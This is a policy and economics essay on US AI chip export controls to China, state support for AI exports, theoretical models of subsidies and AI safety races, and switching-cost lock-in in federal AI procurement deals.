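Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14, 2026, that a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

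By then the main obstacle was China's requirement for its own import licences, which it grants case by case. The US had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The first deliveries under the Chinese licences came in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. At the end of August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*.

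Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, more than forecast. That figure covers the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). The larger number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would buy 96,000 chips at $25,000 each; 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sales yet, or the estimate may be too high. If the estimate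 is right, and the limit of half of US sales applies to the H200 alone, American customers must have bought at least 1.2 million.

Mainland China had probably received tens of thousands of H200s by November. The US government might have allowed a million, if all ten buyers had licences for 100,000 each. If Nvidia paid the tariff on everything it sold that quarter, the government collected up to $600 million.

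### Bargains with allies

The Trump administration replaced the Diffusion Rule's quotas with separate deals, most prominently in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to fund data centres in America at least as large as those it would build at home, and to stop American technology from leaking to others. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. The International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* also lists $20 billion of commercial deals with Saudi Arabia that month.

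Of the two kinds of promise, only guarding a data centre against diversion makes it less likely that the chips end up serving someone Washington wants to exclude. Investing in American data centres is partly a payment for access, but the investor also owns an asset that should earn a return.

The government also tightened the terms for other partners in November 2026. Chinese companies couldn't import the best chips but could rent them in third countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that renting out computing capacity wasn't subject to export controls. A new rule, in force since November 19, blocks much of this renting. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that BIS was reluctant.

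Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training Llama 3.1 405B on that many chips would take almost five years, but smaller jobs, such as adapting an existing model, remain possible below the limit.

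The rule also applies after a chip is delivered. If a data centre in Thailand first serves local banks and then rents a Chinese developer more computing on the same machines than the limit allows, the operator needs permission (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, so ByteDance could presumably keep using foreign chips to choose TikTok videos but not to train a large chatbot.

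A separate part of the rule requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. BIS may consider American companies easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage in these growing markets. Microsoft, for example, can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

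It isn't clear that BIS has the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The bill hasn't become law. A company that loses business under the rule could use that history against BIS in court.

The effect on Nvidia's sales is disputed too. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress expects no effect on total revenue because Nvidia has a backlog of orders. If she is right, the rule will mostly shift chips that would have served Chinese users to other customers.

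### State support for exports

Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed in July 2025, told the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The department's International Trade Administration runs the programme and published its terms in April 2026 in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. Groups of companies, each led by an American one, could apply without having a buyer, but they had to offer a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for a field such as health care or education.

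The department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware, by value, comes from the United States. Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company behind a closed model. The terms exclude partners and open-weight models from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China.

Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in the programme's rollout. Groups had submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline. The department aimed to check each one within 14 working days and decide within another 60 days, so the last decisions were due in September if the applications were complete. The department announced its selection in November.

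The Wall Street Journal reported on November 15, before the announcement, that the administration would name more than two dozen companies as "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies were expected to get faster export licences, help abroad and access to federal finance (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*). The official list covers 33 groups with 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake (Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*).

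The label is confusing because the programme's terms use "National Champion Enterprises" for foreign companies. A Saudi firm, for example, could supply most of the hardware or the AI model in a package for Saudi Arabia, but not in one for Egypt. The exception lets a government buy American technology while building up a domestic company.

American diplomats and trade officials can present a selected package to foreign buyers, and its licence applications can get priority. Selection guarantees neither an export licence nor finance, and the department may still support competitors outside the programme. The department can select every proposal it considers to be in the national interest, so places on the list are not especially scarce. A second route opened on November 30 for groups that already have a particular foreign deal in mind. These groups need to supply only the layers that the buyer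 wants.

Credit could matter more to buyers than promotion. The order provides for loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance. In July 2025 officials planned to use the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances foreign purchases of American goods, according to Mint's *Nvidia, AMD CEOs rally behind President Trump’s AI ‘action plan’*. Selected groups get only a referral to such lenders, which apply their own standards.

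Suppose a foreign telecoms company borrows $500 million to buy American servers and repays $100 million a year for five years. If a US guarantee lowers its interest rate from 9% to 6%, the company saves $15 million in the first year and $45 million over the life of the loan, the same as a 9% discount on the servers. The list price doesn't change, and the Treasury pays nothing unless the company defaults. If there is a 5% chance of a default that costs half the loan, the guarantee has an expected cost of $12.5 million, before counting any fee the company pays.

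### China's offer

China competes partly on models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers offer many open-weight models for free. The buyer still needs hardware, and renting eight H100s for a year at the market index costs about $217,000, whichever country the model comes from. But the buyer doesn't pay a developer for tokens, and nobody can switch off a copy that runs on the buyer's own machines.

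That has become a stronger selling point since the Fable 5 shutdown. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued the US government because its teams lost access to Anthropic's models. A foreign ministry that chose an American closed model would face the same risk and have less chance of winning in an American court.

China also sells hardware. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, has expanded in Europe and Latin America. The Chinese government holds back imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use domestic chips, even though demand for computing is growing. This policy deprives Chinese companies of some capacity now, but it supports suppliers that the US can't cut off. After the remote-access rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures without specifying them.

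### Dependence or capability

Supporters of wide sales argue that a country that builds its AI on American chips and software will find it hard to switch to alternatives. In July 2025 Trump administration officials said that allies' AI should depend on American companies instead of Chinese ones. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would give that market to their Chinese competitors. Kessler defended the H200 decision by saying that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

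Huawei's growth under the export controls supports Huang's point, though China was trying to build its own chip industry before 2022 and would probably have continued anyway. The events of 2026 count against the idea that sales can keep China dependent, because Beijing, wanting to avoid that dependence, turned away most of the chips Washington offered. Roy (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and a defender of exports, had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200.

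The argument is stronger for countries without a chip industry. A Gulf state or a Southeast Asian telecoms company has to buy foreign chips, and software written for Nvidia's chips takes work to move to Huawei's. The exports programme is meant to reach these buyers. But Washington now requires licences in five such countries, which makes American hardware slower and less certain to obtain and gives Huawei a chance to sell its own.

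Critics of sales to China cite military and economic rivalry. Biden's officials feared that advanced chips would strengthen China's armed forces, and the critics add that a fee does not reduce that danger. The scale of even the limited deliveries gives them some support, since a company with 10,000 H200s could train Llama 3.1 405B in about four months. Washington's remote-access rule is also based on their view that Chinese companies gain important capabilities from American chips, wherever the chips are.

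Defenders reply that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips and that the limit on quantities keeps most of the supply in American hands. Both points are true, but a developer with more old chips can do much of what a developer with fewer new ones can, though it will use more electricity. Beijing's refusal of large-scale imports is better evidence against the critics, since a government that urgently needed the chips would presumably have let them in. But Chinese companies could still rent similar chips abroad when Beijing made that choice, which weakens the evidence. If the new rule holds up and Beijing still refuses the H200, the critics' case will look much weaker.

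The critics are mostly right about the fee itself. An H200 has six to seven times the processing power of an H20 by BIS's measure, but the government's share of the final price rose only from 15% to 20%. The charge per unit of computing power therefore fell, unless an H200 sold for at least five times as much as an H20. The tariff also doesn't vary with the buyer, so a retailer that sorts product listings pays the same 25% as a company that works for the Chinese army. BIS has to tell such buyers apart when it decides on licences, using what they declare about themselves and their customers.

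## What a subsidy does, and why rival states match it

The 25% tariff on H200s falls more heavily on whichever side has worse alternatives, Nvidia or its Chinese customers. The benefit of a subsidy is split between buyer and seller in the same way, so the recipient of a computing voucher may keep only part of its value. A common explanation for why states still pay subsidies is that their rivals do too.

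### Who keeps the money

When every chip is already in use, a subsidy for renting chips goes mostly to their owners, because rents rise. If owners can add chips at the same cost as before, rents stay the same and users save the whole subsidy.

Most markets lie in between. The elasticity of supply or demand is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by 1%. In a competitive market, the users' share of a small subsidy is the elasticity of supply divided by the sum of the two elasticities. If supply has an elasticity of 0.5 and demand one of 1.5, users keep 25 cents of each subsidy dollar.

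India limits this leakage by fixing its price list through bids before anyone claims a subsidy, though suppliers who expected subsidised demand could still have bid higher prices.

The market for frontier models is less competitive, because a few developers set their own prices and decide how easily customers can adapt a model. Two theoretical papers examine how these developers respond to government subsidies.

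### A subsidy to the developer

In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) study a market where two competing firms build products, such as assistants for lawyers, on one developer's model. The firms improve the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data) on the developer's machines. Each firm pays the developer one fee for every unit of data used in fine-tuning and another every time a customer uses its product.

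The developer sets both fees first. The firms then choose how much data to use, and finally set their prices. More data improves the product, but the developer's computing costs and the firms' data-cleaning costs both rise with the square of the amount. The state pays a fixed share of the developer's fine-tuning costs.

This subsidy always benefits consumers and the developer. It reduces the developer's costs, so the developer lowers the fine-tuning fee, the firms use more data, and consumers get better products. The two firms can lose if computing is expensive. They then buy little fine-tuning, so the lower fee saves them little, while they spend more on cleaning data and may pay a higher usage fee.

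A subsidy can still cost taxpayers more than consumers gain. Qian and colleagues call a subsidy cost-effective if consumers gain more than the state spends. A subsidy can meet this test only if the cost of computing plus twice the cost of preparing data is below a certain threshold and the subsidy rate is not too high.

The general formula for the threshold is complicated, but it simplifies if the two firms don't compete for each other's customers. In that case, if demand for each product equals 2 plus the quality added by fine-tuning minus the price, the threshold is exactly 1. The table shows three cases in which the cost of preparing data is 0.3, in the model's arbitrary units.

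| Computing cost | Share the state pays | Consumers gain | Developer gains | The two firms gain | State spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.79 | 1.11 | 0.49 | 1.85 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Only the first case is cost-effective. In the second, the subsidy rate is too high, because consumers gain less than the state spends once the rate passes about 55%. In the third, computing costs too much for any subsidy to be cost-effective.

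If the developer's profits count too, all three subsidies are worth more than they cost. A lone developer charges more than its costs and so sells too little, which the subsidy partly corrects. Whether a state should count those profits depends largely on where the developer is, because when a country buys its models from abroad, much of the developer's gain goes to foreigners.

The paper's policy advice doesn't always follow from this result. Qian and colleagues recommend subsidies for fields such as health care and finance, where preparing data is expensive, although their condition implies that subsidies there are less likely to be cost-effective. They also expect subsidies to become more worthwhile as computing gets cheaper, but H100 rents rose over the first nine months of 2026.

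They report that Beijing pays up to 30% of firms' computing costs and Shenzhen up to 50%. The model can't show whether either rate is too high, because nobody has estimated its cost parameters for those cities. It also includes only one developer, so firms can't switch to a rival, and it assumes that answering customers' queries costs the developer nothing. In practice, answering queries takes a lot of computing, and most customers pay for it by the token.

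### A subsidy to the firm that uses the model

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the developer a second way to respond. Besides setting a fee for each unit of use, the developer chooses how open the model is, meaning how much its downloadable weights, documentation, tools and licence terms help others adapt it. One company, the deployer, adapts the model for its users. In a second period, a rival developer offers a similar model at a low fee.

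Openness makes the deployer's work cheaper, but some of the published tools also help it move to the rival. Experience pulls the other way, because what the deployer learns about the first model makes it cheaper to stay. The developer's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is:

- With weak learning, it charges a high fee, opens the model fully and lets the deployer leave. Xu and colleagues call this Harvest.
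- With moderate learning, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the deployer stays (Defend).
- With strong learning, it charges a low fee to encourage use, and the experience this builds up lets it be more open without losing the deployer (Dominate).

The state now pays the deployer a fixed amount per unit of use. The deployer uses the model more, which makes a high fee more profitable for the developer. If learning is barely strong enough for Dominate, the subsidy moves the developer back to Defend, with a higher fee and a less open model.

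The next table shows such a case, calculated from the values in Xu and colleagues' illustrations. The deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is either 0.8 or 2.5, the subsidy is 0.5, and the strength of learning is 0.183.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee in the first period | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| What the deployer pays after the subsidy | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Openness, out of a maximum of 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
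| Use in the first period | 3.41 | 2.07 |
| Use in the second period | 8.53 | 8.10 |
| Developer's profit | 9.55 | 11.65 |
| Deployer's profit | 25.07 | 22.13 |

The state spends 5.08 and leaves the deployer worse off by nearly 3. Users lose as well, because the deployer puts less work into the product.

The bad outcome is possible but unusual. With these values, it occurs only if the strength of learning is between 0.180 and 0.187, about 3% of the range the model covers. In another 6%, the subsidy makes the developer open its AI model fully, and both developers, the deployer and the users gain, before counting the cost to the state. In the rest of the range, the developer keeps the same strategy and fee, and the deployer uses more.

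The sudden jump occurs because the model allows only two fees. A real developer can raise its price by a small amount, such as 5%, so it would probably absorb a little of the subsidy in many cases rather than more than the full subsidy in a few. The model also has a single deployer that doesn't plan ahead and a rival that never changes its fee.

Public support for AI rarely takes exactly this form. Xu and colleagues note that grants of computing time work differently. A researcher who uses free hours on Isambard-AI to adapt an open-weight model pays no fee that a developer could raise. The result applies more directly to a voucher for tokens. A state that issued vouchers could cap the fee, but the developer might then make the model harder to adapt.

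Neither paper tests its predictions on an actual AI subsidy, and the nearest evidence comes from other markets. Xu and colleagues cite a study of American housing vouchers in which a general increase in the vouchers' value raised rents and did little to improve the quality of the homes.

### Two exporters and a third market

A state has less reason to mind a supplier capturing part of its subsidy if the supplier is domestic. Brander and Spencer (1985), in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, explain why a state might pay a domestic company to sell more abroad.

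Two countries each have one firm, and both firms sell only to buyers in a third country. The price is a fixed number, a, minus the firms' total output. If a exceeds the cost of making one unit by 30, each unit earns a profit of 30 minus total output. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the other's output as given.

A firm that gets a subsidy of s per unit maximizes its profit by producing (30 + s − q)/2 units, where q is its rival's output. If the rival gets a subsidy of t per unit, solving for both firms gives the first firm an output of (30 + 2s − t)/3. Without subsidies, each firm makes 10 units and earns a profit of 10 per unit. A state's gain is its firm's profit minus the subsidy it pays, so each state gains 100.

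Now suppose one state pays a subsidy of 6 per unit and the other pays none. The subsidized firm expands to 14 units, and its rival, facing a lower price, cuts back to 8. Each unit earns 8 before the subsidy, so the first state gains 112 and the second 64. The subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to the firm, and the state is better off because its firm takes sales from a foreign competitor.

If the second state also pays 6, both firms make 12 units, each unit earns 6, and each state gains 72. The table gives the first state's gain and then the second's.

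| | Second state pays nothing | Second state pays 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First state pays nothing | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| First state pays 6 | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

Each state gains more by paying a subsidy, whatever the other does. Both would be better off if neither paid, but neither can bring that about alone. The firms benefit, because each earns 144 with the subsidies and 100 without them.

If its rival pays t, a state free to choose any subsidy would pay (30 − t)/4, which is 7.5 when t is 0 and 6 when t is 6. The best subsidy therefore falls as the rival's rises. The two states end up with equal subsidies because they are in the same position, and a state that matched its rival's increase would make itself worse off. If officials do raise a subsidy because a rival has raised its own, this model doesn't explain why.

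The conclusion also depends on how firms compete. Eaton and Grossman showed in 1986 that if rival firms set prices instead of quantities, a state usually does better to tax its exporter than to subsidise it, because the tax leads both firms to charge foreign buyers more. The model in which firms set quantities probably fits the AI industry better when compute is scarce, because although developers post token prices, they must first secure chips and data centres, which limit how much they can sell.

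### The same race with harm to others

Suppose each unit sold by either firm also does harm worth 4 to each state. With no subsidies, the firms sell 20 units in total, so each state suffers harm of 80 and its gain drops from 100 to 20.

Harm on this scale reduces the subsidies from 6 to 3.6 but does not end them. When a state raises its subsidy by 1, its own firm makes two-thirds of a unit more and the rival makes a third of a unit less, so total output rises by only a third of a unit. The state therefore expects 1.33 of additional harm to itself, and it ignores the equal harm to the other state. At a subsidy of 3.6, each firm makes 11.2 units and earns 7.6 on each, or 85.12 in total. The harm to each state is 89.6, so each has a net loss of 4.48.

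If the two states acted together, they would tax exports by 13.5 per unit. Each firm would then make 5.5 units and earn 19 on each before the tax. After subtracting harm of 44, each state would gain 60.5.

These figures leave out the buyers, who gain when output rises and the price falls. Their gain is half the square of total output.

| With harm of 4 per unit to each exporting state | Each state's gain | Buyers' gain | Total for all three countries |
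|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 20 | 200 | 240 |
| Both states pay 3.6 | −4.48 | 250.9 | 241.9 |
| Both states charge a tax of 13.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 181.5 |

Counting buyers' welfare changes the ranking, making the rival subsidies slightly better than no subsidies and the joint tax by far the worst. The two states would charge 7.5 per unit, more than half of that tax, even if the product were harmless, in order to raise the price.

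The result changes if the buyers' country also suffers harm of 4 per unit. The total is then about 152 with the rival subsidies, 160 with none and 137.5 with the joint tax. The best policy for all three countries together is a tax of 3. A subsidy race is therefore bad for the world only if the harm is large or widespread enough to outweigh what buyers gain from cheaper products. For frontier AI, the dispute is largely about the size of that harm.

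### A race on safety

In the export example, harm depends only on how much the firms sell. With powerful AI, the danger also depends on how carefully developers build each model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which haste causes the danger.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, e, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

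If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each can raise its chance of winning by lowering its safety, s. A tiny cut in s raises that chance by the size of the cut divided by μ, the spread of capability. Winning instead of losing is worth s times e, where e is the level of enmity. The cut also slightly raises the risk of disaster if the team was going to win anyway, and the probability that it was is 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s equals μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with a wider spread of capability.

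The table applies the paper's formulas to a maximum capability of 1.5. It gives the probability of disaster.

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity of 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, enmity of 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Halving the enmity between two teams cuts the risk sharply in every column. Surprisingly, knowledge increases the risk, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, takes chances it would otherwise have avoided.

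Later work has challenged the result on information. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises a model in which publishing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a fierce race that a team can almost certainly win by cutting corners. It also describes other work in which a leader that is far enough ahead is better off sharing some technology with a weaker rival if the rival leaves the race.

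Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back. The models seem to disagree because of timing. The teams in the 2013 model choose once, so they can only be tempted by what they know. Firms that choose repeatedly can slow down on condition that the other does too, but only if they can see whether it has.

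### When states pay for the race

The teams in the 2013 model don't buy anything, so the model can't show what a subsidy does. Jensen and colleagues add a price for compute. Each developer divides its compute between performance, which helps it win, and safety. The researchers then ask whether a disaster becomes more or less likely when compute gets cheaper for everyone, as it probably would if rival states all subsidised their developers.

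Whether more compute makes disaster less likely depends on how much harder a model is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute used for them, and that every developer doubles the compute it uses for each. If a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by 1.5%, a developer's odds of avoiding disaster fall by about 16%, from 9 to 1 to about 7.6 to 1. If it lowers safety by only 0.5%, the odds improve to about 10.7 to 1. At 1%, the odds would not change, and no one knows whether the true figure for frontier AI is higher or lower.

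A subsidy to one developer can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on its size. If safety is hard to maintain, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely because it intensifies the race. A very large one makes a disaster unlikely because the recipient gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. But this result assumes that a single authority sets prices for all the developers in the race. If one state heavily backs a national champion, a rival state that pays its own developer closes the gap again.

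Gan tries to separate two reasons developers hurry: each wants the prize for being first, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In his example, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4%. Depending on his assumptions, the prize accounts for 44% to 65% of the difference in risk. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real risks, but they suggest that making developers liable for harm would leave much of the race in place.

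The obvious remedy between states is an agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies a similar model to two countries. A country that holds back alone is exposed to the other, but both are better off if they both hold back. They could still end up racing even when both would prefer a pause. In his example, an agreement holds for about 19 months. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it could pull ahead, and eventually the other would not have time to respond. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues more hopefully that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

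A limit on subsidies might be even harder to monitor than a pause. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but a state can also help its developers through cheap electricity, loans or generous contracts.

### Do states really match each other?

American officials talk as if they were in a race, as the title of the AI Action Plan shows. Rivals tend to treat a company's success as its country's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) quotes research showing that Chinese military analysts linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to those of the United States. Such beliefs would give a state a reason to respond to a foreign company's progress even if no foreign government had paid for it.

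Evidence that states raise subsidies in response to each other is much harder to find. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) claims that the United States and China are rationally neglecting safety to move faster, and cites as evidence that major laboratories have closed safety teams. But companies made those decisions, and competition with other companies could explain them equally well.

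The public computing programmes make more sense as support for science than as attempts to get ahead of a rival state. NAIRR's results must be openly available, so Chinese researchers can read them too, and Singapore gives a discount for sharing data. A government that mainly wanted to beat a rival would probably not attach such terms. India's preference for start-ups and researchers also fits a policy of building up a domestic industry.

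The amounts are also small for a contest between great powers. The NAIRR operations centre will receive $7 million a year. Qian and colleagues put Beijing's computing subsidy at 100 million yuan a year and Shenzhen's at 500 million. If the subsidy covers 30% of each bill, Beijing's money would support about 333 million yuan of spending a year. At the highest rent that SMM reported for an H100 machine, this would rent about 330 machines, or some 2,600 chips if each machine holds eight. Training Llama 3.1 405B on all of them would take more than a year, and many firms have to share the subsidy.

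These are also city budgets. Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu all offer similar support, which may well reflect competition among these cities for the same companies more than competition with America.

Export policy fits the theory better. The American exports programme helps companies compete with Chinese suppliers in third countries. Its help with licences and credit can lower the cost of selling there, much as an export subsidy would. Officials also present the programme as a way to compete with China.

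But in the Chinese market itself, the United States does the opposite of what Brander and Spencer's model recommends. It taxes sales of the H200 and limits their number. China turns away chips that its companies want. Both governments are giving up money for security or independence, aims that the model leaves out. A state with those aims might well increase its support when a rival does, even at a loss.

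Many countries began or expanded AI programmes between 2023 and 2026, but the timing alone doesn't show that they were matching each other. Chatbots became popular and researchers ran short of chips in the same period, so countries that reacted separately to these events would have acted at about the same time. Domestic pressure can be strong. In Canada, requests for public GPU time nearly doubled in a year. To show that states match each other, a researcher would need to find budgets that rose after a rival's announcement by more than domestic demand can explain, or records in which officials give the rival's spending as their reason.

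Companies provide a much clearer case of matching. Three rivals met or undercut OpenAI's $1 offer to federal agencies within two months of it, though no government paid for those discounts.

The available evidence therefore suggests that states subsidise computing time mainly for domestic reasons, and that rivalry matters more in their export policies. The United States and China might agree by treaty to stop financing exports to third countries, but Canada would still have a reason to subsidise computing time, because its researchers are waiting for GPUs.

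## Whether cheap access creates an expectation that it will continue

Once a state has given researchers free GPU-hours, or its officials a $1 chatbot, ending the arrangement may upset people who had come to expect it to continue. "Expectation" can mean three things here. It can be a forecast that the access will last. It can be dependence, which makes losing the access disruptive whatever the user believed. Or it can be a legal claim to keep the access or be compensated for losing it.

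Expecting cheap access to continue is different from depending on it, and users often do one without the other. An agency can know that its $0.47 Gemini offer ends in February 2027 and still organise its work around Gemini. A student may assume that a funder will renew a grant of computing time without needing the renewal. GSA could correct a mistaken expectation by emailing every agency, but the email wouldn't make it any cheaper to stop using the product. Neither expecting access nor depending on it gives anyone a right to keep it.

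### A low price now and a higher one later

A switching cost is the money, time and habits a user gives up to move to another supplier. Tran (2026) notes in *Who Can Change Course?* that leaving a cloud provider can involve rewriting applications for a different interface, transferring large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, rebuilding fine-tuned models and retraining staff. Tran adds that a state can have full legal authority over a public service and still be unable in practice to change its provider without disrupting the service.

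Since the 1980s, economists, notably Paul Klemperer, have studied how suppliers set prices in markets where switching suppliers is costly. The simplest model has two years and two identical suppliers. Suppose serving a user costs either supplier $100 a year, and switching suppliers after the first year costs the user $60. In the second year the rival can't profitably charge less than $100, so the user's current supplier can charge up to $160. Both suppliers compete for that $60 profit per user by cutting their first-year price to $40. The user pays $200 over the two years, which equals the cost of providing the service.

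In this case the first-year discount offsets the later overcharge, and the user loses nothing. The user does lose if the switching cost is $150. The supplier can then charge $250 in the second year, and would be willing to pay the user $50 in the first to win their business. But suppliers seldom pay customers to use their software, so the first-year price falls only to about zero and the user pays $250 in total.

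| Switching cost | Second-year price | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Supplier sets it later | $40 | $160 | $200 |
| $150 | Supplier sets it later | $0 | $250 | $250 |
| $150 | Contract fixes it in advance | $80 | $120 | $200 |

A contract that fixes the second-year price in advance makes suppliers compete on the total price. It saves the user $50 when the switching cost is $150, but nothing when it is $60, because competition has then already lowered the first-year price enough to offset the whole overcharge. The first OneGov prices, between 25 cents and $1 per agency, were about as low as a price can go. That left suppliers almost no room to offset a later overcharge with a bigger discount, so a fixed price could well help agencies.

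The model assumes that buyers look ahead, but the official who accepts a $1 offer may have changed jobs by the time the larger bill arrives, or the bill may come out of a different budget. On the other hand, the model ends after two years, while a real rival can expect revenue from a new customer after that. The rival may therefore pay part of the customer's cost of switching, which limits what the current supplier can charge.

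Switching costs could be large for a government agency. In the earlier example of metered use, an agency with 10,000 users paid Anthropic $864,000 a year after the discount. If moving to another model took each user two hours, and an official's hour costs $60, the move would cost $1.2 million. Anthropic could then more than double its price, to $2 million a year, and switching to a rival that charged $864,000 still wouldn't save the agency money in the first year. The two hours is a guess, since staff who only type questions into a chat window might need much less, and an agency whose AI agents are connected to its databases would need more.

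An agency can make it easier for its staff to switch between models by using several products side by side, although they might find it hard to work without any. At the first published prices, all five OneGov tools together would have cost an agency $3.14.

### Tillipman's warning and the renewals

Procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman applied this reasoning to OneGov in a March 2026 paper. Lock-in means that a user stays with a supplier after the terms worsen because switching is too expensive or disruptive. Tillipman thinks the deals may not create traditional technical lock-in, where an agency's systems work with only one product. She is more concerned about behavioural lock-in, which develops as staff build a tool into their routines and the agency loses the skills to work without it. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she says an agency that leaves faces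 "the disruption of unwinding months of institutional dependency".

Her main remedy is a binding price for the period after the promotion. She also proposes limits on pilot projects, a record of which work depends on each tool, and public disclosure of the long-term terms as a condition of joining OneGov. She wants agencies to secure their exit rights before they adopt a product, because "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal."

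Tillipman bases this on the procurement rules' warning about buying-in, the theory of switching costs, and resellers' published prices. The resellers' pages do show that agencies knew little about what they would pay next. Carahsoft, a distributor of government software, said that Gemini customers would have to renew at a per-user price. Its page for ChatGPT described tiers based on the number of users, and its page for Claude gave only the date access would end.

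The evidence on habit is thinner. Tillipman told a webinar in August that she "would weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account, which is one user's experience. FedScoop also cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation hadn't approved. This suggests that staff who lose an official tool may turn to an unofficial one. It is also some evidence against lock-in to a single supplier, since these people found another tool on their own.

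The autumn renewals were better for agencies than Tillipman had feared. OpenAI's and Anthropic's discounted token prices came with no minimum purchase, so an agency that finds a better product can stop using theirs. Google extended its old price instead of switching to the per-user price that Carahsoft's page had announced. As Tillipman predicted, however, bills still rise sharply for agencies that use the tools heavily.

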